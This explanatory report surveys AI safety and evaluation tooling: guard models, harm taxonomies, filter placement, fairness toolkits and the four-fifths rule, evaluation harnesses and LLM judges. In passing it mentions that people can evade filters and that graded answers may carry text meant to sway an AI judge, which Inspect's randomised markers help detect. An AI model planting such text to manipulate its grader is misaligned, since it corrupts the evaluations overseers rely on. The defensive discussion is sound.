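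A swappable policy also leaves the difficult decisions to whoever writes it. The furniture shop's developer would have to decide whether a figure of speech counts as a threat and describe the difference clearly enough for a model to apply it. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether guard models can apply an unfamiliar policy without reverting to the ideas of safety they learned in training. It notes that an earlier benchmark used rules such as "Never use emojis", which measure general instruction-following more than safety judgment.

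Instead of using a specialised guard model, some developers prompt a general-purpose model to answer "block" or "allow". To reduce false alarms, they may have to reword the prompt, which is harder than moving a threshold because wordings don't fall on a scale from lenient to strict. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes searching automatically for a prompt that allows as many harmless queries as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit. Measuring those shares requires labelled examples, so developers still have to do some of the data collection that a written policy seemed to make unnecessary.

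### Guard models in 2026

Newer guard models learn from much more data. *TRACE* lists 2.8 million training examples for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model, about 200 times as many as Meta collected for the first Llama Guard. The smallest version of YuFeng-XGuard has 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the first Llama Guard has 7 billion. YuFeng-XGuard also explains its classifications and accepts user-defined categories.

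Some new models do narrower jobs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a model that checks only prompts, and argues that a guard model is only as useful as the policy boundary it learns. Others specialise in agents' sequences of actions or in written policies.

These differences make comparisons difficult. *UniGuard* (2026) compares a small guard model with several of these specialist models. Where a model used different labels, the team converted them to "safe" or "unsafe". This puts all the models on one scale, but it hides whether they flag the same kinds of content.

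### How a list of harms spreads

No standard list of harms existed, so Inan and colleagues presented theirs as an incomplete sample. Lists still vary, and the table compares four of them. The Llama Guard 3 categories come from a survey of filters in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025).

| Content | OpenAI endpoint | Llama Guard (2023) | Llama Guard 3 (2024) | ShieldGemma (2024) |
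|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse aimed at one person | Harassment | No category | No category | Harassment |
| Self-harm | Three categories | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Part of dangerous content |
| Weapons | Part of violent illicit acts | Guns and illegal weapons | Indiscriminate weapons | Part of dangerous content |
| Defamation | No category | No category | Defamation | No category |
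| Elections | No category | No category | Elections | No category |

The list of categories a tool uses can change how it classifies a text. "Your driver is worthless scum" is harassment under OpenAI's definition but doesn't fit any category in the 2023 Llama Guard list. The list also affects test results. On Meta's prompts about guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.798, while OpenAI's endpoint, which had no such category then, had 0.035.

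A maker's policy gets into a guard model through the training labels. Under Meta's guidelines for Llama Guard, a reply to a person who expressed an intent to self-harm counted as unsafe if it lacked links to health resources, "even if entirely supportive". Developers who download Llama Guard get a model trained on that judgment.

OpenAI defines hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on eight characteristics, including race and caste. The hate speech rule in ShieldGemma's prompt uses the same phrase and lists the same eight characteristics in the same order. Google's team probably reused OpenAI's wording, although both companies could have taken it from somewhere else. The list omits age, so a claim that nobody should hire old people would not count as hate under this wording, although Microsoft rates it as medium-severity hate.

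One company's classifier can also influence the training data for another organisation's model. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used labels from OpenAI's endpoint to select harmful and harmless chats from public collections. Three other language models then assigned the final categories, but harmful chats that OpenAI's endpoint had missed were less likely to have been selected as harmful.

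Definitions of harm also spread through industry lists. François and colleagues describe the hazard list from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, as a common example. They name nine of its categories, all of which appear in Llama Guard 3. Choi and colleagues also drew on an MLCommons list for their categories. MLCommons built an early safety benchmark that uses Llama Guard to judge other models' answers, so a company that wants a good score needs Llama Guard to classify its model's answers as safe.

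Software frameworks ship these tools with default settings. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail lets developers use safety tools from different makers. Its page on *OpenAI Moderation* lists omni-moderation-latest as the default model, so developers who choose it get OpenAI's thirteen categories without writing a policy. The framework also offers *gpt-oss-safeguard*, but that option requires developers to supply a policy, which gives those who are short on time a reason to choose OpenAI Moderation.

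François and colleagues point out that without a shared list, combining datasets can require costly relabelling. But they argue that existing lists probably overrepresent the views of AI developers and often overlook the needs of particular communities. Tools that share a list may also share its gaps, so a developer who adds a second tool may get less extra protection than expected.

### Filters for finance, medicine and law

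General-purpose filters can miss harm that depends on technical vocabulary. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to hide large haircuts. An answer could help someone misrepresent an asset's value, but a filter that doesn't recognise the financial meaning could let the request through.

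To train a guard model for such cases, the team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and asked GPT-4o to write harmful prompts about them. They added harmless prompts and general conversations to make a dataset of 58,928 examples. Experts in each field labeled the 2,275 examples reserved for testing. The team's model, ExpGuard, beat WildGuard, a general-purpose guard model from 2024, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

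The gain suggests that specialised training helps, but the comparison favours ExpGuard. The team built the training and test data in the same project, so ExpGuard was trained on material similar to the test data and WildGuard was not. Some labels are also debatable. The team labelled a request for a risk-free way to bet across several bookmakers as harmful, while noting that this kind of betting isn't always illegal. A bank might want to block that question, but a site that explains betting odds probably wouldn't.

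### Where to put the filter

A developer also has to decide whether to check the user's prompt, the model's reply or both. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested these options at Microsoft and the AI research company Goodfire. They measured usefulness, the share of requests that ended with a harmless and relevant reply on screen, and harmful exposure, the share that ended with a harmful reply on screen.

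The main test used 1,250 English conversations, with prompts written by trained annotators and replies from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1. The filter was Microsoft's content safety service, set to the medium threshold. A second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot, with replies from GPT-5 and a different filter.

In both tests, checking only the reply gave the highest usefulness of the three options. Checking the prompt as well led to less harmful exposure. The researchers attribute the higher usefulness to the models already handling many harmful prompts safely, so a filter on prompts blocked conversations that would have ended well. With the furniture shop's angry customer, a filter on the reply would check only an apology and an offer to replace the chair.

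In these tests, filtering both prompts and replies, as Microsoft Foundry does by default, reduced exposure to harmful content but made the system somewhat less useful. That may be a sensible default for a company that doesn't know what its customers are building, but a developer with a low-risk product might prefer to check only replies.

The researchers also tried rewriting flagged replies instead of blocking them, and ran the filter again on each new version. In the main test, they did this in 120 conversations (9.6%), and 117 rewritten replies were shown. As many harmful replies were shown as with blocking, but the test was too small to establish that the two methods are equally safe. Rewriting took about half a second on average in the main test and 1.6 seconds in the ToxicChat test. Some rewrites on sensitive subjects left out support information that could have mattered for the user's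 safety.

These results may not carry over to every product. The main test deliberately included many harmful prompts, and the models lacked the standing instructions a real chatbot usually has. Checking only the reply also means the app must wait before showing text. With an agent, the check may come too late, because the agent can act before it writes its final reply. People can evade filters in any of these positions.

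### Why developers struggle to adopt safety tools

François and colleagues report on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners in San Francisco in November 2024. Mozilla and Columbia University organised it to discuss safety tools for open models, which developers can download and run themselves. The meeting's list of obstacles reflects the views of people who already favoured openness and doesn't measure how common each obstacle is.

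The main complaint was a lack of standards. Many tools duplicate one another or don't work together, so adding safety measures takes more time and money. New uses and risks also appear faster than tool makers can respond, and laws on copyright and child sexual abuse material can require separate controls.

Developers also had trouble finding a filter with the right behaviour, speed and accuracy. Filters use memory and delay replies, which can rule them out on a cheap phone. They make mistakes, including more false alarms on text about some groups, and may need retraining as the text they check changes. Most filters in the survey, including ShieldGemma and WildGuard, supported only English, though Llama Guard 3 supported eight languages.

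François and colleagues propose a standard reporting format that would let developers compare filters by features such as categories, languages and speed. They note that the lack of standards particularly affects developers who use open models, because most closed models have some built-in safety measures.

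## Fairness toolkits and cloud bias reports: what they measure by default

Fairness toolkits compare the results of many decisions, such as a year of hiring or lending, across different groups of people, whereas content filters and guard models check one message at a time. Examples include Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. These tools can compare groups in several ways, and the same decisions can pass one comparison and fail another.

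### One set of decisions, two verdicts

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. A model selects 60 from group A and 45 from group B for interviews, and these are exactly the qualified applicants.

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the model selects. Its true positive rate is the share of its qualified applicants whom the model selects.

| Metric | Calculation | Result | Result if the groups were equal |
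|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | 0.60 − 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.45 ÷ 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
| True-positive-rate difference | 60/60 − 45/45 | 0 | 0 |

A common pass mark for the ratio is 0.8, which comes from a US employment guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The model fails that standard, but its true positive rates are equal. The company could get the ratio above 0.8 by also selecting four unqualified people from group B or by rejecting four qualified people from group A, but either change would make the model less accurate.

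Which metric is more useful depends partly on whether the company trusts its record of who is qualified. If it counts people as qualified when a past manager rated them highly, and managers underrated group B, the model could copy that bias and still have equal true positive rates, but the selection rates would show a gap. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* similarly explains that comparing selection rates rests on an assumption that the data either misrepresent the world or accurately record an unjust situation.

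Selection rates are also easier to measure, because they require only the model's decisions. To calculate a true positive rate, the company has to know which rejected applicants were qualified, and employers seldom find that out.

An overall selection rate can still mislead. Fairlearn cites a study of 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men were more likely than women to get in, but women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. Of 85 departments, four showed bias against women and six showed bias against men. A company can check for this by breaking its results down further, but smaller groups produce more differences by chance.

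### What each toolkit shows first

AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists eight metrics that Clarify can compute on a dataset before training. The first, class imbalance, compares the number of people in each group, regardless of their outcomes. In the hiring example it is zero, because each group has 100 people. The second compares the groups' rates of positive outcomes and gives 0.15. Someone who reads only the first line of the report would miss this difference.

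Clarify has eleven more metrics for a trained model's predictions. According to AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, a model can't satisfy all the ideas of fairness behind these metrics at once. AWS leaves the choice to customers, who should pick metrics that are "conceptually appropriate for the application and the situation".

AWS no longer accepts new Clarify customers, but existing ones can still use the service. AWS plans no new features, and it calls the bias metrics "standardized arithmetic". That is true of the formulas, but a team that writes its own code to replace Clarify also has to maintain it and remember to run it. In September 2026, the documentation for Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for security problems, still recommended creating Clarify jobs, which a new AWS customer can't do.

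The metrics guide for Fairlearn, an open-source library, starts with demographic parity, or equal selection rates across groups. One function returns the difference between the highest and lowest rates, and another returns their ratio. The guide then covers equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. Fairlearn sets no pass mark for any of these metrics. The library is still maintained, with version 0.14.0 released on 7 June 2026, according to *fairlearn* on the package index piwheels. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard charts comparisons between groups alongside other information, such as where a model makes most of its errors.

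IBM's AI Fairness 360 calls the selection-rate ratio "disparate impact", and its tutorials do suggest a pass mark. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, quote one that uses data on medical spending. It describes a result as typically fair if

1 − min(DI, 1/DI) < 0.2

where DI is the ratio. The hiring example scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and fails. The formula is another way of writing the four-fifths rule, although the tutorial has nothing to do with employment. Because the toolkit is open source, developers who have a copy can keep using it, with the same tutorials, even if nobody updates it.

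### How an employment guideline got into software

The four-fifths rule began as a way to save time. Watkins and Chen (2024), in an updated version of the 2022 report, trace it to guidance that California issued in 1972. Its drafters wanted a statistical test, but the staff who would enforce the guidance couldn't realistically run one. By one participant's account, 80% was a compromise between a camp that wanted 70% and one that wanted 90%.

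US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), was facing up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to find the serious cases. Agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact". Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it involves few people.

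In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the guideline into a formula for any dataset with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. They named the formula after disparate impact, the legal term for harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. They defined disparate impact as a low ratio, which the guideline had treated only as evidence of it. Their formula also divided the minority's rate by the majority's, instead of by the highest rate. If group B were the majority in the hiring example, the formula would divide 0.60 by 0.45 and get 1.33, which passes. Under the guidelines, the ratio would still be 0.75.

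Some toolkits avoid this problem by accepting any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, whichever group comes first. One of them, Aequitas, also applies that range to other metrics, such as the false positive rate. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of one group and 1.3% of another would fail, although the difference is only three people in a thousand.

Watkins and colleagues examined seven toolkits in February 2022, and all except Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold. The four with public download figures had more than 600,000 downloads between them, though one developer can download a package many times. Fairlearn's developers chose to leave out the threshold, but the researchers found a data scientist who looked for one there, couldn't find it, and took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360.

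The software may outlast the guideline. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned as of July 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The change would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

### Why the ratio is not the legal test

Watkins and colleagues object that toolkits present one small, optional part of a legal process as if it were the whole. A user who sees a metric called "disparate impact" with a pass mark may think that passing makes the model legal. Some documentation encourages this belief. The maker of the toolkit Audit-AI called the 80% threshold "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Product documentation from the AI monitoring company Fiddler calls disparate impact "the only legal metric available".

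*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) explains that courts work differently. A person who sues an employer must first present evidence, usually statistical, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

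The four-fifths ratio can help only with the first step, and it isn't decisive there. Courts have accepted cases with ratios above 0.8 and rejected some with ratios below it, particularly when few people were involved. Raghavan and Kim imagine a firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women. The ratio is 0.67, but if the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have suggested bias against men. Courts therefore often use statistical significance tests, which estimate how likely a gap of that size would be by chance. In the example with 60 and 45 people, a standard test gives a probability of roughly 3% to 5%. That is significant at the common 5% cutoff but not at the stricter 1% cutoff, and a court may use either.

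Outside US employment law, the 80% line has even less authority. Watkins and Chen note that the main US fair-lending regulations don't mention it in this context, yet two of the toolkits they surveyed used it in products for finance.

The objection is convincing about the law, but the evidence of harm is weaker. Download counts and documentation show that many people could have drawn the wrong legal conclusion, but not how many did, or whether any company defended a discriminatory model because it had passed a toolkit's tests.

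### The case for a simple screen

A crude rule can still help a company decide what to examine more closely. The four-fifths ratio takes seconds to calculate and requires no record of who was qualified. In the hiring example, it could prompt the company to check whether its definition of "qualified" is fair to group B. If the definition is fair, the company has lost little by checking.

The original reason for such a simple rule has mostly disappeared, since any laptop can now run the statistical tests that were impractical in 1972. But with enough data, those tests detect differences too small to matter. The ratio measures the size of a gap, so a sensible screen might report both the ratio and the test result.

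The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap affects far more Black applicants. If the toolkit compared rejection rates instead, it would report that the second employer rejected 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, a ratio of 2.7.

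The bigger problem comes when developers treat the screen as a target. Raghavan and Kim describe firms that test a hiring model, remove the data contributing to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The firm may then avoid lawsuits without knowing why the gap arose. It can also choose a cutoff score at which the groups' selection rates happen to be similar, even if the model ranks one group much lower. If a recruiter later works down the ranking, that group will still be disadvantaged.

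### The argument of "Out of Context"

A developer who downloads a toolkit can inspect and change its formulas, but customers of a cloud service often have less control. Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out of Context* that this makes fairness a basic problem for AI sold as a generic service.

1. Whether a system is fair depends on how people use it.
2. A company that sells one service to many customers can't know all their uses.
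3. The company must still make choices that affect fairness, such as which data to train on, so those choices will be wrong for some customers.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since the hiring example shows that two metrics can be reasonable for a single use. Lewicki and colleagues cite COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The maker replied that a given prediction was equally reliable for each group. The two sides were using recognised but conflicting definitions of fairness.

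The second premise applies better to some services than others. A company that sells a general face-analysis tool may have little idea how customers use it. Hiring software vendors know that their customers are hiring, but they may not know which country's law applies. Lewicki and colleagues report that the commercial hiring-assessment vendors that made concrete claims about fairness all referred to the four-fifths rule. Many were American companies with customers around the world, including in the UK and the EU, where the rule has no equivalent in law.

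In the third step, the researchers tested how well four companies' services estimated people's ages from photographs. Amazon's average error was between 7 and 9 years for each of the four racial groups, but for Asian people aged 60 and over it was almost 20 years, compared with about 5 for younger Asian people. A business that saw only the results by race would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal if most of its customers are retired.

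The team also examined Microsoft's automated service for building models, which tries many models on a customer's data and recommends the one that scores best on a chosen performance measure. On a set of German credit records, the recommended model was up to 12% more biased than an available alternative, measured by selection rates for men and women. Models with less bias were sometimes only slightly less accurate. Google's equivalent service gave customers only the final model, so they couldn't choose a fairer one.

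These tests show that a generic service can have hidden weaknesses, but they don't show that customers would do better without it. A small company that trained its own age estimator might have even fewer photographs of older people. The argument therefore supports checking a service before using it more than avoiding such services altogether.

### Whether settings and documentation solve the problem

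Companies can tell customers about a service's limits and let them adjust the service. Lewicki and colleagues recommend better documentation and suggest that customers test services on their own cases.

This works fairly well when the disputed choice is a setting. In 2023, IBM's bias-monitoring service offered only one fairness metric, the selection-rate ratio, so a customer who thought true positive rates mattered more couldn't measure them there. Clarify avoids that problem by offering many metrics and letting the customer select which groups to compare. But the customer then has to choose, which Lewicki and colleagues note is difficult even for experienced AI practitioners. A small team without that experience may prefer a tool with these choices already made, though they will be wrong for some teams.

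Settings help less when the problem is in the model itself. A customer of Amazon's age estimator could select any fairness metric and still get the same 20-year errors, because Amazon chose the training data. Documentation could warn the customer about these errors, but the only remedy might be to use another service.

Documentation also has to reach the person making the decision. Fairlearn's documentation now has a section titled "The Four Fifths Rule: Often Misapplied", which warns that the rule can give an "unjustified feeling of legal invulnerability". A developer who takes the 80% figure from another toolkit's tutorial may never read that warning. Interviews and surveys of practitioners are better evidence of how people use these tools than documentation is.

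Customer testing is probably the strongest part of the reply, since the customer knows how the system will be used and the provider doesn't. But testing requires suitable data and access to the system. Lewicki and colleagues point out that anyone can send test images to a face-analysis service, while sellers of complete hiring or medical systems often allow only a controlled demonstration. Customers of those products may have to rely on what the seller chooses to disclose.

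### What carries over to language models

Fairness toolkits were designed mainly for models that sort people, such as loan applicants, into accepted and rejected. Language models produce text, so there is often no selection rate to compare. Raghavan and Kim consider selection-rate tests poorly suited to tools that write about job candidates. If a model summarises applications for a recruiter, it might describe men as ambitious and equally qualified women as helpful. That wording could influence whom the recruiter interviews, even though the model hasn't selected anyone.

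The older metrics still apply when a language model makes a decision. If it sorts applications into "interview" and "reject", a company can compare selection rates between groups. Similarly, the owner of a content filter can check whether it blocks acceptable messages from one group more often than from another. Both checks require knowing who belongs to which group, and a chatbot's owner may not have that information.

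For ordinary text, developers can count some feature of the output and compare how often it appears across groups. Oracle's *Release Notes* describe a March 2025 addition to the company's fairness library that measures whether a language model produces more toxic text about one group than another. If 10 of 1,000 replies about group A were toxic and 20 of 1,000 about group B, the difference would be one percentage point and the ratio 0.5. That ratio is well below 0.8, but the 0.8 threshold was a compromise about hiring, and there is no reason to expect it to separate acceptable from unacceptable differences in toxicity.

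The count also depends on the method used to label replies as toxic. If a classifier wrongly flags text about group B more often, as some filters do for certain groups, the model could appear biased when the error is in the classifier. The developer would have to read a sample of the flagged replies to find out.

AWS now handles language models separately from models that work on tables of data. For language models, it points former Clarify users to fmeval, an open-source library with tests for toxicity and stereotyping, and to the evaluation service on Bedrock. It warns that the Bedrock tools do not replace bias detection for models that work on tables. A bank that uses one model to approve loans and another to answer customers' questions therefore needs two sets of tests, and cannot use the results for one model to judge the other.

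## Evaluation harnesses: how preset tests and scoring rules become standard

Users of a fairness toolkit supply their own data, but an evaluation harness comes with the test questions, the wording of each prompt and the rule for marking the answers. These presets can greatly affect a model's score. In 2023, one model scored 64% on one version of a well-known test and 49% on another.

### What a harness fixes

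lm-eval, the open-source harness from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, covers more than 60 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to EleutherAI's *LM Evaluation Harness*. A developer can run one with a single command. Each test has a task file, which EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes as the configuration that turns a dataset into prompts and replies into a score. The table shows some of its settings, with the values that EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* gives for a task whose author sets nothing.

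| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The wording around each question | None |
| Solved examples | How many questions with answers the model sees first | 0 |
| Output type | Whether the model writes an answer or the harness measures how likely each given answer is | Written answer |
| Filters | How to pick the final answer out of a longer reply | None |
| Repeats | How many times the model attempts each question | 1 |
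| Decontamination | Whether to check for test questions that the model may have seen in training | Off |

Settings vary between tasks, and users can change the presets. NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type*, which documents the version of lm-eval on NVIDIA's platform, uses 25 solved examples in its sample settings for ARC, a set of science questions. EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* lists new prompt formats in version 0.5 that can switch a task from multiple choice to written answers when the user adds one word to the task's name.

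The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes another open-source harness called *Inspect*. It divides each evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer, such as having the model criticise its own draft, and the scorer marks the result. Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations.

Small differences between scorers can change whether a reply is marked correct. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* describes one scorer that, by default, accepts a reply only if it ends with the correct answer, and another that accepts the answer anywhere in the reply. If the correct answer is "Paris", the first scorer rejects "Paris is the capital of France" and the second accepts it. Both would accept "It isn't Paris".

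A harness also needs a rule for replies it can't score. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, a reply in the wrong format counts as incorrect. If a second model acts as judge and its verdict is unreadable, the question is left out of the average. In the institute's example, a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict, and Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% based on only the first two. If judges fail more often on difficult questions, the reported accuracy will be too high, so developers should check how many answers the score covers.

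### Two ways to mark a multiple-choice question

Suppose the furniture shop tests a model with this question: "Which wood lasts longest outdoors? A. Pine, B. Teak, C. Birch, D. Beech." The correct answer is B. The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of the model's reply.

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 |
| A | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 |
| All other tokens together | 0.15 |

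If the harness scores by answer likelihood, it can compare only the probabilities of the four letters. B is the most likely, so the model gets the point.

If the harness scores generated text, the model starts with its most likely token, "The", and might write "The best choice is teak". A rule that accepts only a letter marks this wrong, although teak is correct. A filter that recognises the names of the woods would mark it right. But the model might instead write "The answer is A", which would mean the likelihood rule gave it a point for a question it would get wrong in conversation.

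Some harnesses measure the likelihood of the full answer instead of the letter. Suppose the probability of "Teak" after "B" is 0.6 and the probability of "Pine" after "A" is 0.9. The full answer then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 for teak and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 for pine, so the harness takes pine as the model's answer and marks it wrong.

This method also penalises long answers, because every extra token lowers the answer's total probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.35, while two tokens with 0.8 each give 0.64. A harness can correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, in which case the longer answer scores higher. Whoever writes the task decides whether to apply this correction.

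Likelihood scoring avoids mistakes in extracting an answer from text, but some companies don't give outsiders their models' probabilities. It also fits poorly with models that reason in writing before they answer. The May 2026 version of lm-eval blocks the use of likelihood scoring with this kind of reasoning, according to its release notes (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*). Earlier versions allowed the combination and failed without warning. Inspect's standard multiple-choice method uses generated text (UK AI Security Institute, *Solvers*).

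Generated text is closer to what customers see, but its scores depend on the filter that extracts the answer. In the discussion of Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user reported that the model Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" and then invented another passage. The harness compared the whole text with the answer and marked it wrong. Hugging Face replied that it had found other problems in the same test's scoring.

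### The 2023 dispute over MMLU scores

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used lm-eval for its public Open LLM Leaderboard. One of the leaderboard's tests was MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software. Meta had adapted the MMLU team's code, which compared the likelihoods of the four answer letters, while lm-eval compared the likelihoods of full answers. Hugging Face also tried HELM, a Stanford University test suite that uses Perspective to score toxicity. For MMLU, HELM required the model to generate the correct letter. The table gives the scores for four of the eight models.

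| Model | Original code (letter likelihood) | HELM (generated letter) | lm-eval (full-answer likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B beat both LLaMA models under lm-eval and lost to both under the other two methods. The gap between the strongest and weakest models in the table was 37 percentage points under the original code and about 19 under lm-eval. A company choosing a model from the leaderboard could have picked a different one because of a preset it didn't know about.

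For each of the eight models, the scores from the original code and HELM differed by no more than 2.4 points, although the original code used likelihoods and HELM used generated text. All three methods showed the model five solved examples before each question, which probably taught it to reply with a letter. The two scoring rules can therefore disagree on a question like the one about wood and still give almost the same total on a long test.

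Hugging Face's comparison doesn't show how much of lm-eval's difference came from the scoring rule, because lm-eval's prompt also left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". Separating these effects would require making one change at a time.

Volunteers soon changed lm-eval to match the original method, and Hugging Face began updating the leaderboard. In a forum reply about why the leaderboard had stalled, Hugging Face said it had spent a week investigating the scores and needed to run the models again. The leaderboard covered more than 11,000 models before Hugging Face archived it. As it grew, any further change to the scoring would have required retesting more models, which gave the team a reason to keep the existing rule even if a better one appeared.

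Other companies have reasons to copy an established rule. NVIDIA advertises that a tool for building custom tests can score multiple-choice questions "with lm-evaluation-harness parity". Customers can then compare new results with scores from lm-evaluation-harness, but NVIDIA has to reproduce that harness's scoring rules.

A popular harness doesn't stop model developers from using other methods. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores using non-standard prompts, citing a Google blog post about Gemini. Stanford published its own prompts and the models' answers in full so others could check them.

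### How version numbers let maintainers correct a test

Fixing a test makes comparisons with older scores misleading unless users know about the change. EleutherAI therefore tells task authors to raise a task's version number after any breaking change and to describe the change in the task's notes.

Inspect's collection of ready-made tests labels each test's version with a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could affect scores, such as a new prompt or a corrected answer. The letter changes when developers need to call the test differently. Results from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, but results from 3-A and 4-A may not be.

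The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench, a test based on machine-learning competitions, to show how changes to a test can make scores hard to compare. In February 2026, version 4-B raised the time limit for each problem to six minutes. The institute gives illustrative scores of 90.9% for GPT-4o on the old version and 95.5% for GPT-5 on the new one. Some or all of that improvement could come from the extra time.

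A developer can run GPT-4o on the new version, where it gets 92.0%, or pin the old version and run GPT-5 on it, where it gets 94.0%. The gap falls from 4.6 points to 3.5 on the new version or 3.1 on the old one. By the institute's rule of thumb, differences within about two standard errors are noise. The standard errors in the example are between 4 and 7 points, so even a fair comparison wouldn't show that GPT-5 is better.

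Open maintenance has exposed some serious mistakes. Sutawika and colleagues list an error that dropped the body of the question from RACE, a reading test, and another that corrupted answers containing brackets in GPQA, a test of advanced science. A function meant to calculate a median could return another value from the list. Several fixes came from first-time contributors, who could find the mistakes because the code is public.

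However, version numbers help only if people notice them. A company that chose a model using faulty RACE scores would have to read the release notes to learn of the error, and scores already published in papers and product announcements remain unchanged. Version numbering also depends on contributors recognising that a change affects scores.

### When another model is the judge

Many replies have no single correct wording, so developers often use a second model to judge them. Microsoft Foundry has built-in evaluators that do this. Microsoft's *General purpose evaluators* describes judges that score coherence and fluency from 1 to 5, where a reply passes with 3 or more. The customer selects the judge model. For harmful content, Microsoft hosts the judges and scores severity from 0 to 7, where a reply passes with 3 or less.

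Customers can change these pass thresholds, which strongly affect the headline result. Microsoft defines the defect rate as the share of test items whose severity is above the threshold. Suppose ten replies get severity scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6. The same replies have a defect rate of 20% at the default threshold and 40% at a threshold of 2.

The default may also be wrong for a particular product. The hate test, like Microsoft's content filter, rates insults as low severity if they don't mention a social group, so the furniture shop's chatbot could probably call a customer "worthless scum" and still pass.

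Microsoft's tests don't match its filters exactly. A factual answer about the Holocaust would probably pass the violence test, which rates descriptions of real events as low severity if they aren't graphic or glorifying. The default content filter may rate the same answer as medium severity and block it, so an AI history tutor could pass its safety test and still have answers blocked in use.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers if the developer doesn't name a judge. This preset could also mislead developers. A model that wrongly answers that birch lasts longest outdoors might approve its own mistake, though the default prompt gives the judge the marking criterion for each question. Developers can set Inspect to stop with an error if they haven't named a judge, or use a panel of judges that decides by majority.

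A judge's grades can also vary between runs, because models usually generate words partly at random. The answer being graded may contain text designed to influence the grade. Inspect puts a random code on the markers around the answer so the judge can detect forged ones.

With an open harness, developers can keep the same judge prompt and, if the model remains available, the same judge. Customers of Microsoft's hosted safety judges don't choose the model. If Microsoft replaced a judge model, that alone might change a customer's defect rate, and the customer might be unable to run the old judge for comparison. Microsoft's *Evaluate models, prompts, and agents* cautions that a model's score doesn't prove an answer correct and recommends human review of unexpected failures.

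### What predicts the influence of a safety benchmark

Harness maintainers often build on benchmarks that researchers have published. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied which of these become influential and whether their code works. They compared 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks between November 2022 and November 2024 with 382 other papers on the same topics. The topics were jailbreaks, false statements by models, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input.

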